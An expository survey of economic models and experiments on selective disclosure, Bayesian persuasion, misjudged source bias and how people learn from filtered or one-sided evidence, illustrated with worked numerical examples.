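Even a learner who knows exactly how the advisor chooses what to disclose may act as the advisor wishes more often than they would with full information. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge must convict or acquit a defendant and wants to make the correct decision. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent.

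The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The judge knows these choices, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict 30 percent of defendants if the investigation always revealed the truth. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that indicates guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

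Out of 100 defendants, this investigation points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, concludes that each of these 60 defendants has a 50 percent chance of being guilty, and convicts them all. The other 40 are certainly innocent and go free. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions, twice the number of guilty defendants, even though the judge has made no mistake in reasoning.

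The judge's beliefs are nevertheless right on average. They are 50 percent in 60 cases and zero in 40, which averages to the original 30 percent. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of possible beliefs Bayes-plausible if it meets this requirement:

Σ (probability of ending up with a belief) × (that belief) = the starting belief.

They prove that this is the only restriction Bayes's rule places on the beliefs an investigation can produce. The naive learner in the vaccine example violates it, because someone who starts at 50 percent and ends up nearly certain of the danger, whether or not it is real, has an average final belief close to 100 percent.

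The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision is all or nothing. The judge convicts at a 50 percent belief in guilt just as at 100 percent, so the prosecutor can design the investigation to raise the belief only to 50 percent, which allows some innocent defendants to be convicted along with the guilty. If the sentence rose in proportion to the judge's belief, and the prosecutor cared only about its average length, no investigation would help the prosecutor. The judge in the example gains nothing, because the investigation leads to correct decisions in 70 of the 100 cases (30 guilty defendants convicted and 40 innocent ones acquitted), the same number as acquitting everyone.

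However, Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that this prosecutor commits to an investigation in advance and cannot conceal or distort its outcome. An advisor who passes on one of two headlines has less control over the evidence, because someone else writes the headlines, but isn't held to a rule for choosing between them.

### Keeping the learner in the dark

Bird and Frug (2026), in *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, study an advisor much like the one in the vaccine example. In each period the advisor sees two independent items of evidence and must disclose exactly one, a setup they call selective forced disclosure. The learner knows this and updates correctly. Bird and Frug ask whether the learner must eventually find out the truth, as someone shown an endless series of random items would.

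So far, the advisor who favours "dangerous" has followed the same rule whether or not the vaccine is safe. An advisor who knows whether it is safe can do more, by choosing differently in the two cases on mornings with one headline of each kind. The share of alarming headlines can range from a minimum, if the advisor shows one only when both are alarming, to a maximum, if the advisor shows one whenever possible.

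| Chance that a headline points to the truth | Possible share of alarming headlines if safe | Possible share if dangerous | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/5 | 16–64% | 36–84% | 36–64% |
| 4/5 | 4–36% | 64–96% | none |

When the ranges overlap, the advisor can produce the same share of alarming headlines in both states. To show 50 percent, for example, the advisor picks the alarming headline on 71 percent of mixed mornings if the vaccine is safe and on 29 percent if it is dangerous. Each kind of headline is then equally likely in both states, so seeing one doesn't change an informed learner's belief. The learner can know what the advisor is doing and still never learn whether the vaccine is safe.

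Bird and Frug call the condition for this "keeping in the dark". Let G and B be the two states, let θ_G be the probability that an item points to G when G is true, and let θ_B be the probability that an item points to G when B is true. The ranges overlap if

θ_G² ≤ 2θ_B − θ_B².

The left side is the smallest share of G-items the advisor can show when G is true, and the right side is the largest share the advisor can show when B is true. With "dangerous" as G, the inequality holds at an accuracy of 3/5 (0.36 ≤ 0.64) but fails at 4/5 (0.64 > 0.36). When items are equally accurate in both states, it holds up to an accuracy of 1/√2, or about 71 percent.

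For an advisor who picks one item from *n*, the ranges overlap when φⁿ is at most 1/2, where φ is the accuracy of an item. Apart from the borderline case, this is the same threshold as for driving a naive learner to the false state. A learner who knows about the selection is therefore no harder to keep from learning the truth. But the knowledge limits the damage, because the learner stays uncertain instead of becoming sure of something false.

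An advisor whose ranges do not overlap can still delay learning. At an accuracy of 4/5, a learner becomes 99 percent sure of the truth in about six days under random disclosure. If the advisor shows the misleading headline whenever there is one, a learner who knows this needs about 29 days.

### An advisor who starts out knowing nothing

Showing 50 percent alarming headlines in both states requires the advisor to know whether the vaccine is safe. Bird and Frug ask whether an advisor without that knowledge can also prevent learning. In their model, the state is either Green or Blue, and each calls for a different reform. A politician will enact a reform once sufficiently sure which one is right, but the bureaucrat who would have to carry it out prefers no reform. At the start neither knows the state, and both consider Green and Blue equally likely. In each round the bureaucrat sees two items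 and must show the politician one.

The bureaucrat can't block learning in the first round. At an accuracy of 3/5, both items are green in 36 percent of cases if the state is Green and in 16 percent if it is Blue, and the bureaucrat must then show a green one. The two items differ in 48 percent of cases in either state. If the bureaucrat shows the green item in a share α of those cases, the politician sees green with probability 36 + 48α percent in the Green state and 16 + 48α percent in the Blue state. The gap is 20 percentage points whatever α is. The bureaucrat would need a different α in each state to close it, but can't tell which state it is from one green and one blue item.

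The bureaucrat does gain an advantage over time, because the politician never sees one of the two items in each round. If the bureaucrat picks which item to show at random for seven rounds, the majority of the seven unseen items matches the true state 71 percent of the time. In round eight, whenever the two new items differ, the bureaucrat shows the one that contradicts this majority. The politician then sees green with probability 36 + 48 × 0.29 ≈ 50 percent in the Green state and 16 + 48 × 0.71 ≈ 50 percent in the Blue state. A small random adjustment makes the two probabilities exactly equal, so the item shown in round eight carries no information about the state. With only five unseen items, the majority is right 68 percent of the time, and green remains slightly more likely in the Green state.

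Bird and Frug show that after the first seven items, whatever they were, the bureaucrat can block the politician's learning for good. The politician's belief that the state is Green stays at one of eight values between 0.055 and 0.945. The extremes occur if all seven items agree, which gives odds of 1.5⁷, or about 17 to 1. A politician who requires 95 percent certainty will therefore never enact a reform, even though the genuine evidence keeps arriving forever. More complicated strategies work even against a politician who requires only 92.5 percent.

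This kind of blocking eventually becomes possible whenever the keeping-in-the-dark condition holds with strict inequality, but that may be too late to help the bureaucrat. At 65 percent accuracy, the same calculation gives 11 rounds instead of seven, and a politician who sees five items of the same colour in a row is already more than 95 percent sure.

### An advisor who wants approval

The bureaucrat only wants to prevent learning, but more often an advisor wants the learner to reach a particular conclusion. Bird and Frug also study this case, using the example of a company that reports regularly to a credit rating agency. The company knows whether it is sound, and each period it sees two items and discloses one. The agency gives the company a good rating in each period if it is confident enough that the company is sound, and can withdraw the rating later.

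With the judge's numbers, the agency starts with a 30 percent belief that the company is sound and gives a good rating once that belief reaches 50 percent. Items have an accuracy of 3/5. The company shows a favourable item whenever it can until the belief reaches the threshold. Four favourable reports in a row can raise it from 30 to 36, 42, 49 and then 56 percent. The company then switches to a pattern of reports that is equally likely whether or not it is sound, so the belief stays at 56 percent and the company keeps its good rating. Every sound company eventually gets a good rating, and so do some unsound ones, so at least 53 percent of companies end up with one, compared with 30 percent if the agency learned the truth.

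The theoretical maximum is 60 percent, as for the prosecutor. This company falls short because the last favourable report raises the agency's belief above 50 percent, which is higher than the company needs. It can come closer if, when it is sound, it sometimes shows an unfavourable item even though it could have shown a favourable one. This makes a favourable report less convincing, and the company can adjust how often it does this so that the belief rises to exactly 50 percent. A sound company would normally have no reason to hold back good news, so in these periods a favourable report is followed by a waiting phase of uninformative reports, which cancels the advantage of showing it. By repeating this, the company can get as close to the maximum as it likes.

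Unlike the prosecutor, who could reach 60 percent only with a binding commitment, the company needs no commitment, because each step is in its own interest given what the agency expects. The one exception is when the starting belief is so close to the threshold that a single favourable report would push it across, here between 43 and 50 percent. The company then cannot come arbitrarily close to the maximum, because a favourable report would secure the rating at once and leave no waiting phase to offset the advantage.

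### When the truth must come out

Bird and Frug then generalise beyond pairs of items. Each period the advisor sees some data and submits a report, and a rule determines which reports the data permit. In each state of the world, the advisor can produce a certain set of report patterns, meaning long-run frequencies of each kind of report. Their "manipulation-proof law of large numbers" states that if no two states have a pattern in common, the learner will eventually identify the true state, whatever the advisor does or knows.

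The rule can also allow some lying. The same framework covers an advisor who sees only one headline a day, so cannot choose which to show, but can sometimes invent one. At an accuracy of 3/5, the ranges for the two states begin to overlap when the advisor can invent a headline on one day in six.

To find out the state, a learner may have to track more than the average report. In another of Bird and Frug's examples, an analyst draws three numbers, each of which is −2, 0 or 2, discards one as unrepresentative, and reports the mean of the other two. Positive numbers are more common in one state and negative numbers in the other. If the difference is moderate, the analyst can make the reports average zero in both states, but the reported values still occur with different frequencies, so a learner who tracks how often each one occurs will find out the state. If the difference is small enough,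 the analyst can make the frequencies identical too.

Conversely, if two states have more than one pattern in common, an advisor who knows the state can produce any Bayes-plausible set of long-run beliefs with finitely many values. In the vaccine example, suppose the friend initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the vaccine is dangerous, and will refuse it if that rises to 50 percent. The advisor chooses at the outset to show either 60 or 40 percent alarming headlines, and sticks to that pattern. If the vaccine is dangerous, the advisor always chooses 60. If it is safe, the advisor chooses 60 with probability 3/7 and 40 with probability 4/7. After enough headlines, the friend can tell which pattern the advisor chose. If it is 40, the friend concludes that the vaccine is safe. If it is 60, the friend thinks there is exactly a 50 percent chance that the vaccine is dangerous, and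 refuses it.

The friend ends up refusing the vaccine in 60 percent of cases, though it is dangerous in only 30 percent. The advisor doesn't have to select headlines very often to achieve this. An impartial source, which tosses a coin on mixed mornings, reports alarming headlines 60 percent of the time when the vaccine is dangerous and 40 percent when it is safe. The advisor effectively does the same in 70 percent of cases. In the remaining 30 percent, the vaccine is safe, but the advisor reports alarming headlines 60 percent of the time, as an impartial source would if it were dangerous.

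With more than two states, the learner may be able to tell some of them apart but not others. Bird and Frug consider a low, a medium and a high state, in which the probability that an item is favourable is, for example, 20, 50 or 80 percent. The low and high states have no pattern in common, but the medium state shares some with each. If the state is medium, the advisor picks one of the other two at random and imitates it. A learner who starts with an 80 percent belief in the medium state and 10 percent in each of the others eventually rules out one of the extremes but still gives the medium state 80 percent. A politician who would act only when fairly sure of one of the extreme states will therefore never act.

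### Extreme anecdotes

Haghtalab and colleagues model evidence that varies in strength, unlike the mostly yes-or-no evidence in the examples so far. An advisor has a number of anecdotes, each equal to the true value of some quantity plus a random error, and passes one on to a learner. The learner then chooses an action, such as how often to wear a mask during an epidemic. Both want the action to reflect the true danger, but the advisor wants it somewhat higher than the learner does. The learner knows about this difference and how many anecdotes the advisor has.

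The learner subtracts the average size of the exaggeration, so their estimate is right on average. But the advisor can't stop exaggerating. If the learner expected a mild exaggeration and subtracted only that, the advisor would gain by choosing a slightly stronger anecdote. The learner would come to expect this and subtract more, and so on. This stops only when more extreme anecdotes become so erratic that the advisor would lose more from the learner's imprecise estimate than they would gain from the exaggeration. Even a small disagreement can therefore lead to highly unrepresentative anecdotes, and as the disagreement grows, the advisor ends up sending the most extreme one available.

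This makes the learner's estimate less precise, and how much less depends on the distribution of the errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the most extreme of a very large number of anecdotes is fairly predictable, so the learner can correct for it well. Still, the most extreme of a million such anecdotes is only about as informative as the average of fewer than 20 picked at random.

Under the Laplace distribution, extreme errors are more common and having more anecdotes stops helping. In units where one random anecdote has a variance of 2, the most extreme of a very large number has a variance of about 1.6, even after the learner's correction. A friend who shares the learner's preferences, knows the truth and has two anecdotes can pass on the one closer to the truth, which has a variance of 0.5. The learner is then better off listening to the friend than to an expert with different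 preferences and a million anecdotes. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that this could explain why people ignore experts whose backgrounds differ from their own, which in their model is a sensible choice rather than a prejudice.

The exaggeration also hurts the advisor, because it makes the learner's action less accurate without shifting it on average. An advisor who could commit to a rule in advance, as a newspaper with a reputation to protect might, would choose the most informative anecdote, however much the advisor and learner disagree. For many common distributions, and with enough anecdotes to choose from, the most informative anecdote is the one closest to the advisor's best estimate.

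Antić and Pei's *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) finds a similar pull toward the extremes when people hand down stories. In one interpretation of their model, parents who want their children to study hard choose which anecdotes about the rewards of studying to pass on, including some they heard from their own parents. Stories sometimes fail to reach the next generation. As this becomes rarer, parents become more selective, and in the limit they pass on only the most favourable kind of story.

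The apple sellers do the opposite, disclosing more as buyers become surer that the sellers have counted, because a seller who states the number of apples has nothing left to hide. When a parent tells one more success story, it also reminds the child that the family had more time in which it could have collected and suppressed stories of failure. The more reliably stories travel, the more failures the child suspects, so only a very strong success story is worth telling. The result applies to equilibria that meet certain plausibility conditions. In some other equilibria, parents hide even the best stories, because children would take them as a sign that their parents were concealing a great deal.

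### What the learner has to know

The informed learners in these models know a great deal. Bird and Frug's politician knows how accurate the items are, that the bureaucrat sees exactly two per round and must show one, and what strategy the bureaucrat follows. The items are independent, and the state never changes. The friend in the vaccine example would need to know all of this too, and a typical newspaper reader knows almost none of it.

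Some of this ignorance can hurt the advisor. In Dai and colleagues' version of the prosecutor story, the prosecutor first carries out a public investigation and can then run further tests in private, revealing only the results that help. If the judge knows how many extra tests the prosecutor can run, the prosecutor can run that many uninformative tests and disclose them all to prove that nothing is missing. If the judge is unsure enough of the number, the prosecutor cannot prove this and may do worse than under full commitment.

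Whether that happens depends on what the prosecutor could still gain after the public investigation. In the original example, the prosecutor has nothing left to gain because the judge either convicts already or is certain of innocence, so the conviction rate stays at 60 percent. Dai and colleagues give another example in which the receiver has three possible actions and the sender prefers higher ones. At even odds, the receiver takes the middle action. The sender could then run a decisive private test and disclose the result only if it is good. A receiver who suspects this has reason to treat silence as bad news, even when the sender has run no further tests.

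How much the learner needs to know about the advisor's strategy depends on whether the ranges overlap. At an accuracy of 4/5 they don't, so the friend can tell whether the vaccine is safe by counting alarming headlines. If at least 64 percent of the headlines are alarming in the long run, the vaccine is dangerous, and if at most 36 percent are, it is safe. The friend needs to know only that the advisor picks one of two headlines and how accurate the headlines are.

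At 3/5, the friend can tell whether the vaccine is safe by counting headlines only if the share of alarming ones falls outside the overlap. The advisor who favours "dangerous" shows 64 percent alarming headlines about a safe vaccine, which is just inside it. The same share could come from an advisor reporting on a dangerous vaccine who chooses almost evenly, picking the alarming headline on 58 percent of mixed mornings. The friend can't tell these advisors apart, however many headlines they see. Their final belief depends on how likely they thought each kind of advisor was before the first headline.

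## Why does trust in the source survive experience?

The friend in the vaccine example can't tell from one advisor's headlines whether the advisor chose them selectively. Most people can also compare an advisor with other outlets and, on some questions, with later events, which could eventually reveal the bias. Several economic models show how trust can survive these comparisons, even in people who update their beliefs by Bayes's rule.

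### Measuring new sources against an old one

A reader can judge a new source's slant only by comparing it with something else, often a source they have used for years. In *Learning Source Biases*, Hu, Kovach and Li (2023) analyze what happens when the reader is wrong about the familiar source.

In their model, each period brings a new quantity ω to estimate, such as how dangerous this week's health scare is. It varies around an average of zero with a variance of 1. Each source *i* reports

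X_i = ω + b_i + ε_i,

where b_i is the source's constant slant and ε_i is a random error with variance v_i. The reader sees the reports but never ω itself. They are open-minded about the slant of unfamiliar sources, but completely certain, and wrong, about the slant of some familiar ones.

For each of those familiar sources, let Δ_i be the slant the reader believes it has minus its real slant, and let ν_i = 1 ÷ v_i be its precision. Hu and colleagues prove that the reader's mistakes combine into a single number, the total misspecification:

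T = (Σ ν_i Δ_i) ÷ (1 + Σ ν_i).

In the long run, the reader misjudges the slant of every unfamiliar source by exactly T, and their estimates of ω are off by −T on average.

For example, the friend has read one newspaper for years and is sure it is neutral. In fact, it overstates every danger by 1 unit, and its precision is 1. Then Δ = 0 − 1 = −1, and T = −1/2. The newspaper's reports average 1, but the friend expected an average of 0. The friend has ruled out slant, and so attributes half of the excess to real danger and half to random error, because the two have the same variance. The friend therefore thinks dangers have averaged 0.5. When a new, neutral outlet reports an average of 0, the friend concludes that it plays dangers down by 0.5 and adds 0.5 to everything it reports.

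Ten neutral outlets would average out random errors but would not correct the mistake, because the friend would add 0.5 to each outlet's report. If each has a precision of 1, the friend's expected squared error falls from 0.75 with the newspaper alone to 0.33 with all eleven sources. But 0.25 of that comes from the mistake about the newspaper, and no number of new outlets can remove it.

Hu and colleagues apply this to a Republican voter who thinks Fox News is more neutral than it is, CNN is more liberal than it is, and their own opinions are middle-of-the-road. All three mistakes place things too far to the left, so the voter comes to see new outlets as more liberal than they are. This would help explain the "hostile media effect", in which people on opposing sides each think news coverage favours the other. In one experiment Hu and colleagues cite, students read a balanced story about their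 college football team and thought it favoured the rival, even when they believed it came from a newspaper in a neutral town. The experiment doesn't show how the students acquired this misperception.

#### Fact-checking and other corrections

Fact-checking in this model reduces a source's random errors but not its slant, which is a fair description of its effect on a truthful but selective source. Fact-checking an unfamiliar source always helps the reader, because T does not depend on unfamiliar sources, but fact-checking a familiar one can backfire. If the friend's newspaper becomes four times as precise, the friend relies on it more as a yardstick, and T goes from −0.5 to −0.8.

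Fact-checking can also upset an accidental balance between opposite biases. A friend may read two equally precise newspapers and think both are neutral, when one overstates danger by 1 and the other understates it by 1. The friend's two mistakes cancel. Making either newspaper four times as precise moves T from zero to 0.5 in one direction or the other. Hu and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers with limited time should prioritize lesser-known sources.

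Correcting the reader's belief about the familiar source reduces T directly. The effect is less predictable if the reader also has to learn how noisy the sources are. A reader who can't reconcile the reports concludes that all the sources are noisier than they are and relies on them less, which partly offsets the bias. In the one-newspaper example, this lowers the friend's average error from 0.5 to 0.33. But partly correcting a larger misperception, from 3 units to 2, raises the average error from 0.27 to 0.33, because the friend regains confidence in the sources faster than they lose the bias. The friend's expected squared error still falls.

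A source whose slant the friend knows correctly reduces the error. It enters the formula with Δ = 0, so it adds to the denominator but not to the numerator. One such source lowers the friend's error from 0.5 to 0.33 if its precision is 1, and to 0.1 if its precision is 8. A neutral outlet that the friend suspects of slant doesn't reduce the error in this way. Seeing the outcomes directly is like having a source of known slant and unlimited precision, and it eliminates the error about new sources. Readers can check sports results and election counts this way, but they can't directly see a vaccine's rare side effects or what would have happened under a policy that nobody tried.

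### Using one's own judgement as the yardstick

People also compare what a source reports with what they would have concluded themselves. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) assume that everyone considers their own reasoning unbiased, but that some people's reasoning is slightly biased.

Each period in their model raises a new issue, such as how well masks work or how much fraud there was in an election. A person reaches a rough conclusion from logic and experience, then sees what a source reports, and never learns the truth. Gentzkow and colleagues measure accuracy by the correlation with the truth and bias by the correlation with the conservative position, which is in fact unrelated to the truth. If the person's own reasoning has accuracy *a* and bias *b*, and the source has accuracy α and bias β, the person's long-run trust in the source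 is

trust = α + (b × β) ÷ a.

Trust here means how accurate the person believes the source is. The table compares an unbiased person with one who has a slight conservative bias (*b* = 0.1). Both are poor, but not useless, at working out the truth for themselves (*a* = 0.2).

| Source | Real accuracy | Bias | Trust of an unbiased person | Trust of a slightly conservative person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
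| Neutral | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Conservative | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Liberal | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The conservative person trusts the conservative source more than the neutral one, even though the neutral one is more accurate. Someone with an equally slight liberal bias would do the reverse. The effect is large because the person's own reasoning is weak. Even a perfect source would have a correlation of only 0.2 with that reasoning, so the person takes a small amount of agreement as strong evidence of accuracy. The conservative source has a correlation of 0.14, of which 0.06 comes from shared bias. Dividing 0.14 by 0.2 gives a trust of 0.7.

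The same division affects how the person sees politics in general. Someone who knows the conservative position on each issue will notice that it has a correlation of 0.1 with their own conclusions and infer that it has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, when the real figure is zero. If they are unsure how good their own judgement is, they may take unexpectedly strong agreement as a sign that their judgement is better than they thought. In the model, this can make people overconfident but never underconfident.

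Reading more widely may not help. Gentzkow and colleagues find that seeing every source in every period can reduce disagreement, leave it unchanged or increase it, because the person judges all of them by the same faulty standard. Having no trusted standard would be worse, because the person could then never rule out that a given source was always right, always wrong or unrelated to the truth. The remedy is a better standard, such as a record of how earlier issues turned out, which the model excludes by assumption.

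A strong opinion about one question can have a similar effect. *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) studies people who doubt whether a source is as informative as it is supposed to be. They revise their trust and their belief together, so a surprising report lowers their trust in the source.

Suppose a friend is 90 percent sure that the vaccine is dangerous after months with the advisor who favours "dangerous". The friend then tries a new outlet, believing it equally likely to be reliable, meaning that 80 percent of its reports are correct, or worthless, meaning that its reports are no better than coin tosses. The friend's trust in the outlet falls from 50 to 34 percent if its first report is that the vaccine is safe, and rises to 60 percent if the report is that the vaccine is dangerous. Noor and Yang show that this produces a form of confirmation bias in someone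 who follows Bayes's rule.

This distrust would fade if the friend kept reading, because a worthless outlet would not keep giving the same answer four times in five. After about 24 reports, the friend would be roughly 90 percent sure that the outlet was reliable and the vaccine safe. But a friend who gives up after two or three unwelcome reports remains distrustful.

### Misreading a contact's silence

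People also get news from friends and relatives, and may know which of them pass on only one side. Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti (2023), in *Learning from Shared News*, show that people who know this can still be misled if they misjudge how much news their contacts receive.

In their model, each person receives a piece of first-hand news in some periods but not others. "Normal" contacts share whatever they get, while "dogmatic" contacts share only news that favours one conclusion and otherwise stay silent. Everybody knows which contacts are dogmatic, and nobody invents or alters news. People's only mistake is that they underestimate how often their contacts receive news, so they read too little into silence.

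In one version of the vaccine example, the vaccine is safe, and the friend and three contacts each receive a headline on 80 percent of days. As before, a headline has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth. All three contacts pass on only alarming headlines. The friend knows this but thinks each contact receives a headline on only 50 percent of days.

Each contact sends an alarming headline on 32 percent of days (0.8 × 0.4) and is silent on the other 68 percent. An alarming headline multiplies the friend's odds of "dangerous" by 1.5. Silence should multiply them by 0.76, since a silent contact has often suppressed good news, but the friend multiplies them by only 0.875. Each contact therefore moves the friend's log-odds toward "dangerous" by an average of

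0.32 × 0.405 − 0.68 × 0.134 ≈ 0.039 per day.

The friend's own headlines move the log-odds toward the truth by 0.065 per day. One dogmatic contact is not enough to outweigh this, but three together move the log-odds the other way by 0.117 per day, and the friend becomes 99 percent sure of the wrong answer in about three months. Someone else whose three contacts share only reassuring headlines becomes sure of the opposite, that the vaccine is safe, even though all the headlines both people see come from the same fair process.

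Bowen and colleagues show that beliefs diverge in this way only if people misperceive their contacts' sharing and the news is of low enough quality, meaning that each item is not too likely to point to the truth. The table gives the upper limit on quality for a friend with three one-sided contacts, who actually receive news on 80 percent of days.

| How often the friend thinks contacts receive news | The friend ends up wrong if items are correct less than |
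|---|---|
| Almost never | 80% of the time |
| On 50% of days | 63% of the time |
| On 75% of days | 52% of the time |

Even a minor misperception can mislead people, as Bowen and colleagues emphasise, but the last row shows that this happens only when the news is barely more accurate than a coin toss.

The limit on quality also falls as people gain normal contacts, who share everything. One such contact would be enough to bring the friend in the example back to the truth. But if the friend then had twice as many contacts of each kind, six one-sided and two normal, the friend would go wrong again, because the friend's own first-hand news would not have doubled. This is one way social media could increase polarisation without changing the mix of people anyone listens to.

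Better news can help, for instance if an aggregator combines several items into one. A summary that follows the majority of three independent headlines is correct 65 percent of the time, just above the 63 percent that the friend needs. But better news can increase division at first. If most people are wrong, a moderate improvement leads only some of them to the truth, while the rest remain wrong.

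Bowen and colleagues use the model to simulate American opinion on climate change. In 1997, 46 percent of both Democrats and Republicans thought that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2021, 82 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans thought so. Modest misperceptions and slightly one-sided contacts were enough to reproduce this pattern in the simulation. The mechanism could therefore be strong enough to explain the split, but other causes, such as politicians' own statements, could produce the same figures.

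The friend may not notice the mistake about how often contacts receive news, because alarming headlines on 32 percent of days fit two explanations equally well. Either the vaccine is safe and the contacts receive news on 80 percent of days, or it is dangerous and they receive news on 53 percent. A friend who considered both explanations could use the headlines they had seen themselves to choose between them. The friend could also ask the contacts how many headlines they had seen, including those they did not share.

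In the model, people never consider that they might be wrong about the rate, and Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold if people can learn the true one. They defend the assumption with laboratory studies in which people kept underreacting to missing information despite feedback. *News We Like to Share* (Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019), one of the experiments they cite, also supports the idea of one-sided contacts, since participants shared news that favoured their own candidate more often than other news.

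### Advisors who protect their reputation

The sources so far have a fixed slant or a fixed habit of sharing. An advisor who expects people to check their advice can behave differently when less is at stake. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an advisor with unknown motives. An advisor, even one with an agenda, becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An advisor with an agenda gains little by misleading people about a minor question and risks losing the chance to mislead them about a major one, so it can be in the advisor's interest to tell the truth for a long time before deceiving them.

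Suppose that of 100 advisors, 50 are honest, 25 mislead people at every opportunity, and 25 mislead people only on important questions. Someone picks an advisor at random, asks nine minor questions and checks the answers. If all nine are correct, the advisor is not one who misleads at every opportunity, and the chance that the advisor is honest rises from one-half to two-thirds. Ninety more correct answers would not raise it further, because the remaining dishonest advisors answer minor questions just as honest ones do. Only an important question can distinguish them, and the person may have acted on the answer before being able to check it.

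In Sobel's model, people stop trusting an advisor once they catch the advisor in a clear lie. Benabou and Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, extend the model to advisors whose information is imperfect, such as company insiders and financial gurus. A wrong forecast may then be an honest mistake, so an opportunistic advisor can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

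Ordinary forecasting errors can hide deliberate ones for years. If an honest forecaster is right 80 percent of the time, one who deliberately reverses one forecast in ten is still right 74 percent of the time. An observer who sees every outcome, and at first thinks the second forecaster is equally likely to be honest or cheating, needs about 440 forecasts to become 99 percent sure of the cheating. With weekly forecasts, that takes more than eight years. If honest forecasts were always right, the first reversed forecast would reveal the cheating.

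Checking individual items against outcomes is even less useful when an advisor discloses selectively, because every item is true. The friend would have to count how often the advisor passes on alarming headlines about products that later prove safe. An advisor who favours "dangerous" does so 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an impartial one. If the friend starts out undecided between these two kinds of advisor, about 39 such headlines are enough for 99 percent confidence. This test is practical if the advisor covers many products and their safety soon becomes clear, but it doesn't help with a single vaccine whose safety is still in question.

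Concern for reputation can distort an honest advisor's reports as well. Suppose the friend thinks that an advisor is equally likely to be honest or to be an alarmist who always reports danger, and that an honest advisor would report danger half the time. One report of danger lowers the friend's trust in the advisor's honesty from 50 to 33 percent, while one report of safety raises it to 100 percent. An honest advisor with something more important to tell the friend next month therefore has a reason to report "safe" now, even if the evidence points to danger.

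Economists have extended the models of Sobel and of Benabou and Laroque to cover this case. If the honest advisor cares enough about future influence, the advice may carry no information. The friend would then be wrong to treat a reassuring report as proof of honesty, because both an honest advisor and a clever alarmist might send one to gain trust.

### The advisor–guesser game

Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, tested how people judge an advisor whose motives they don't know. In their online experiment with 262 participants in Japan, a virtual pot was either blue, with three blue balls and two red ones, or red, with the opposite mix. In each round, an advisor drew three balls, putting each one back, and told a guesser "blue" or "red". The guesser then guessed the pot's colour. The colour stayed the same for 10 or 20 rounds, and nobody learned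 it until the end.

Some advisors earned money when the guess was correct, and others when the guesser chose a particular colour. Guessers knew only the chance that their advisor was unbiased, which was 50, 80 or 100 percent depending on the session. In some sessions, the guesser also drew one ball per round.

In theory, guessers who draw no ball of their own should always follow the advice, because even an advisor who is probably biased may be honest, and they have no other evidence. Guessers who do draw their own have two reasons to hesitate. A long run of identical hints is what a biased advisor would send. A change of hint suggests that the advisor is honest, but also that the evidence for the new colour is weak, because an honest advisor changes the hint only when the draws as a whole start to favour the other colour.

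When bias was possible, guessers without their own draws followed human advisors only about 75 percent of the time. They were less likely to follow a hint that had just changed or one that the advisor had repeated many times. When they knew that the advisor was unbiased, they were still less likely to follow a changed hint, but repetition no longer had this effect. Kamijo and colleagues conclude that people take consistency as a sign of bias and revision as a sign of limited knowledge, and trust the advice less in both cases.

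These guessers' suspicion did not help them much. The possibility of bias made them less willing to follow correct hints, but they still followed incorrect ones at a relatively high rate. After the game, guessers whose advisors had changed their hints more often were more inclined to believe that those advisors were unbiased. In the first ten rounds, however, unbiased human advisors changed their hints 3.7 times on average and biased ones 2.9 times, a difference that was not statistically significant. In theory, biased advisors should never have changed their hints. Many of the unbiased advisors' changes came from poor use of the evidence, since about 90 percent of their hints followed the majority colour of the latest three balls and ignored earlier draws.

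A guesser's own draws served as a partial check. Guessers who had them followed incorrect hints less often, though they were not clearly more accurate overall. A single ball per round is weak evidence, right only 60 percent of the time, but the advisor couldn't choose which ball the guesser saw.

Kamijo and colleagues also replaced some of the human advisors with computer programs and told the guessers exactly how these worked, including that they could be biased and made errors 10 percent of the time. Guessers followed the programs somewhat more often than human advisors. The gap was widest, at about 15 percentage points, for biased advisors, which steered guessers toward one colour whatever the evidence showed. Each version of the experiment had only about 20 guessers, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

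## Do people allow for what they are not shown?

Some people correct for missing information and others ignore it, even when they know exactly how the source chooses what to disclose. In Kamijo and colleagues' experiment, the guessers did not know whether their advisor was biased, which could explain their mistakes. Other experiments exclude this explanation because participants know the full disclosure rule.

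### Estimating a number from a filtered sample

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) ran such an experiment at the University of Bonn. In each task, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more the closer their estimate was to the average of the six. They first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerised "information source" then showed them more numbers. If they had guessed "above", the source showed all the remaining numbers over 100, plus some lower ones if there were fewer than three high ones. If they had guessed "below", it showed the low numbers instead. Enke compares this to social networks that leave out stories contradicting a user's stated views.

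The participants knew all of this and could start only after correctly answering questions about how the source worked. Correcting for the missing numbers was also simple. The possible numbers below 100 average 70, so someone who had guessed "above" only had to count each missing number as 70.

In one task, the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90, and participants who guessed "above" saw only the first four. Their estimate depended on whether and how they allowed for the two they didn't see.

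| Treatment of the two missing numbers | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Count each as 70, the average of the low numbers | 110 |
| Count each as 100, as if the source had picked at random | 120 |
| Ignore them and average the four visible numbers | 130 |

The true average was 110. The median estimate was 120, compared with 110 in a control group that saw a 70 in place of each missing low number.

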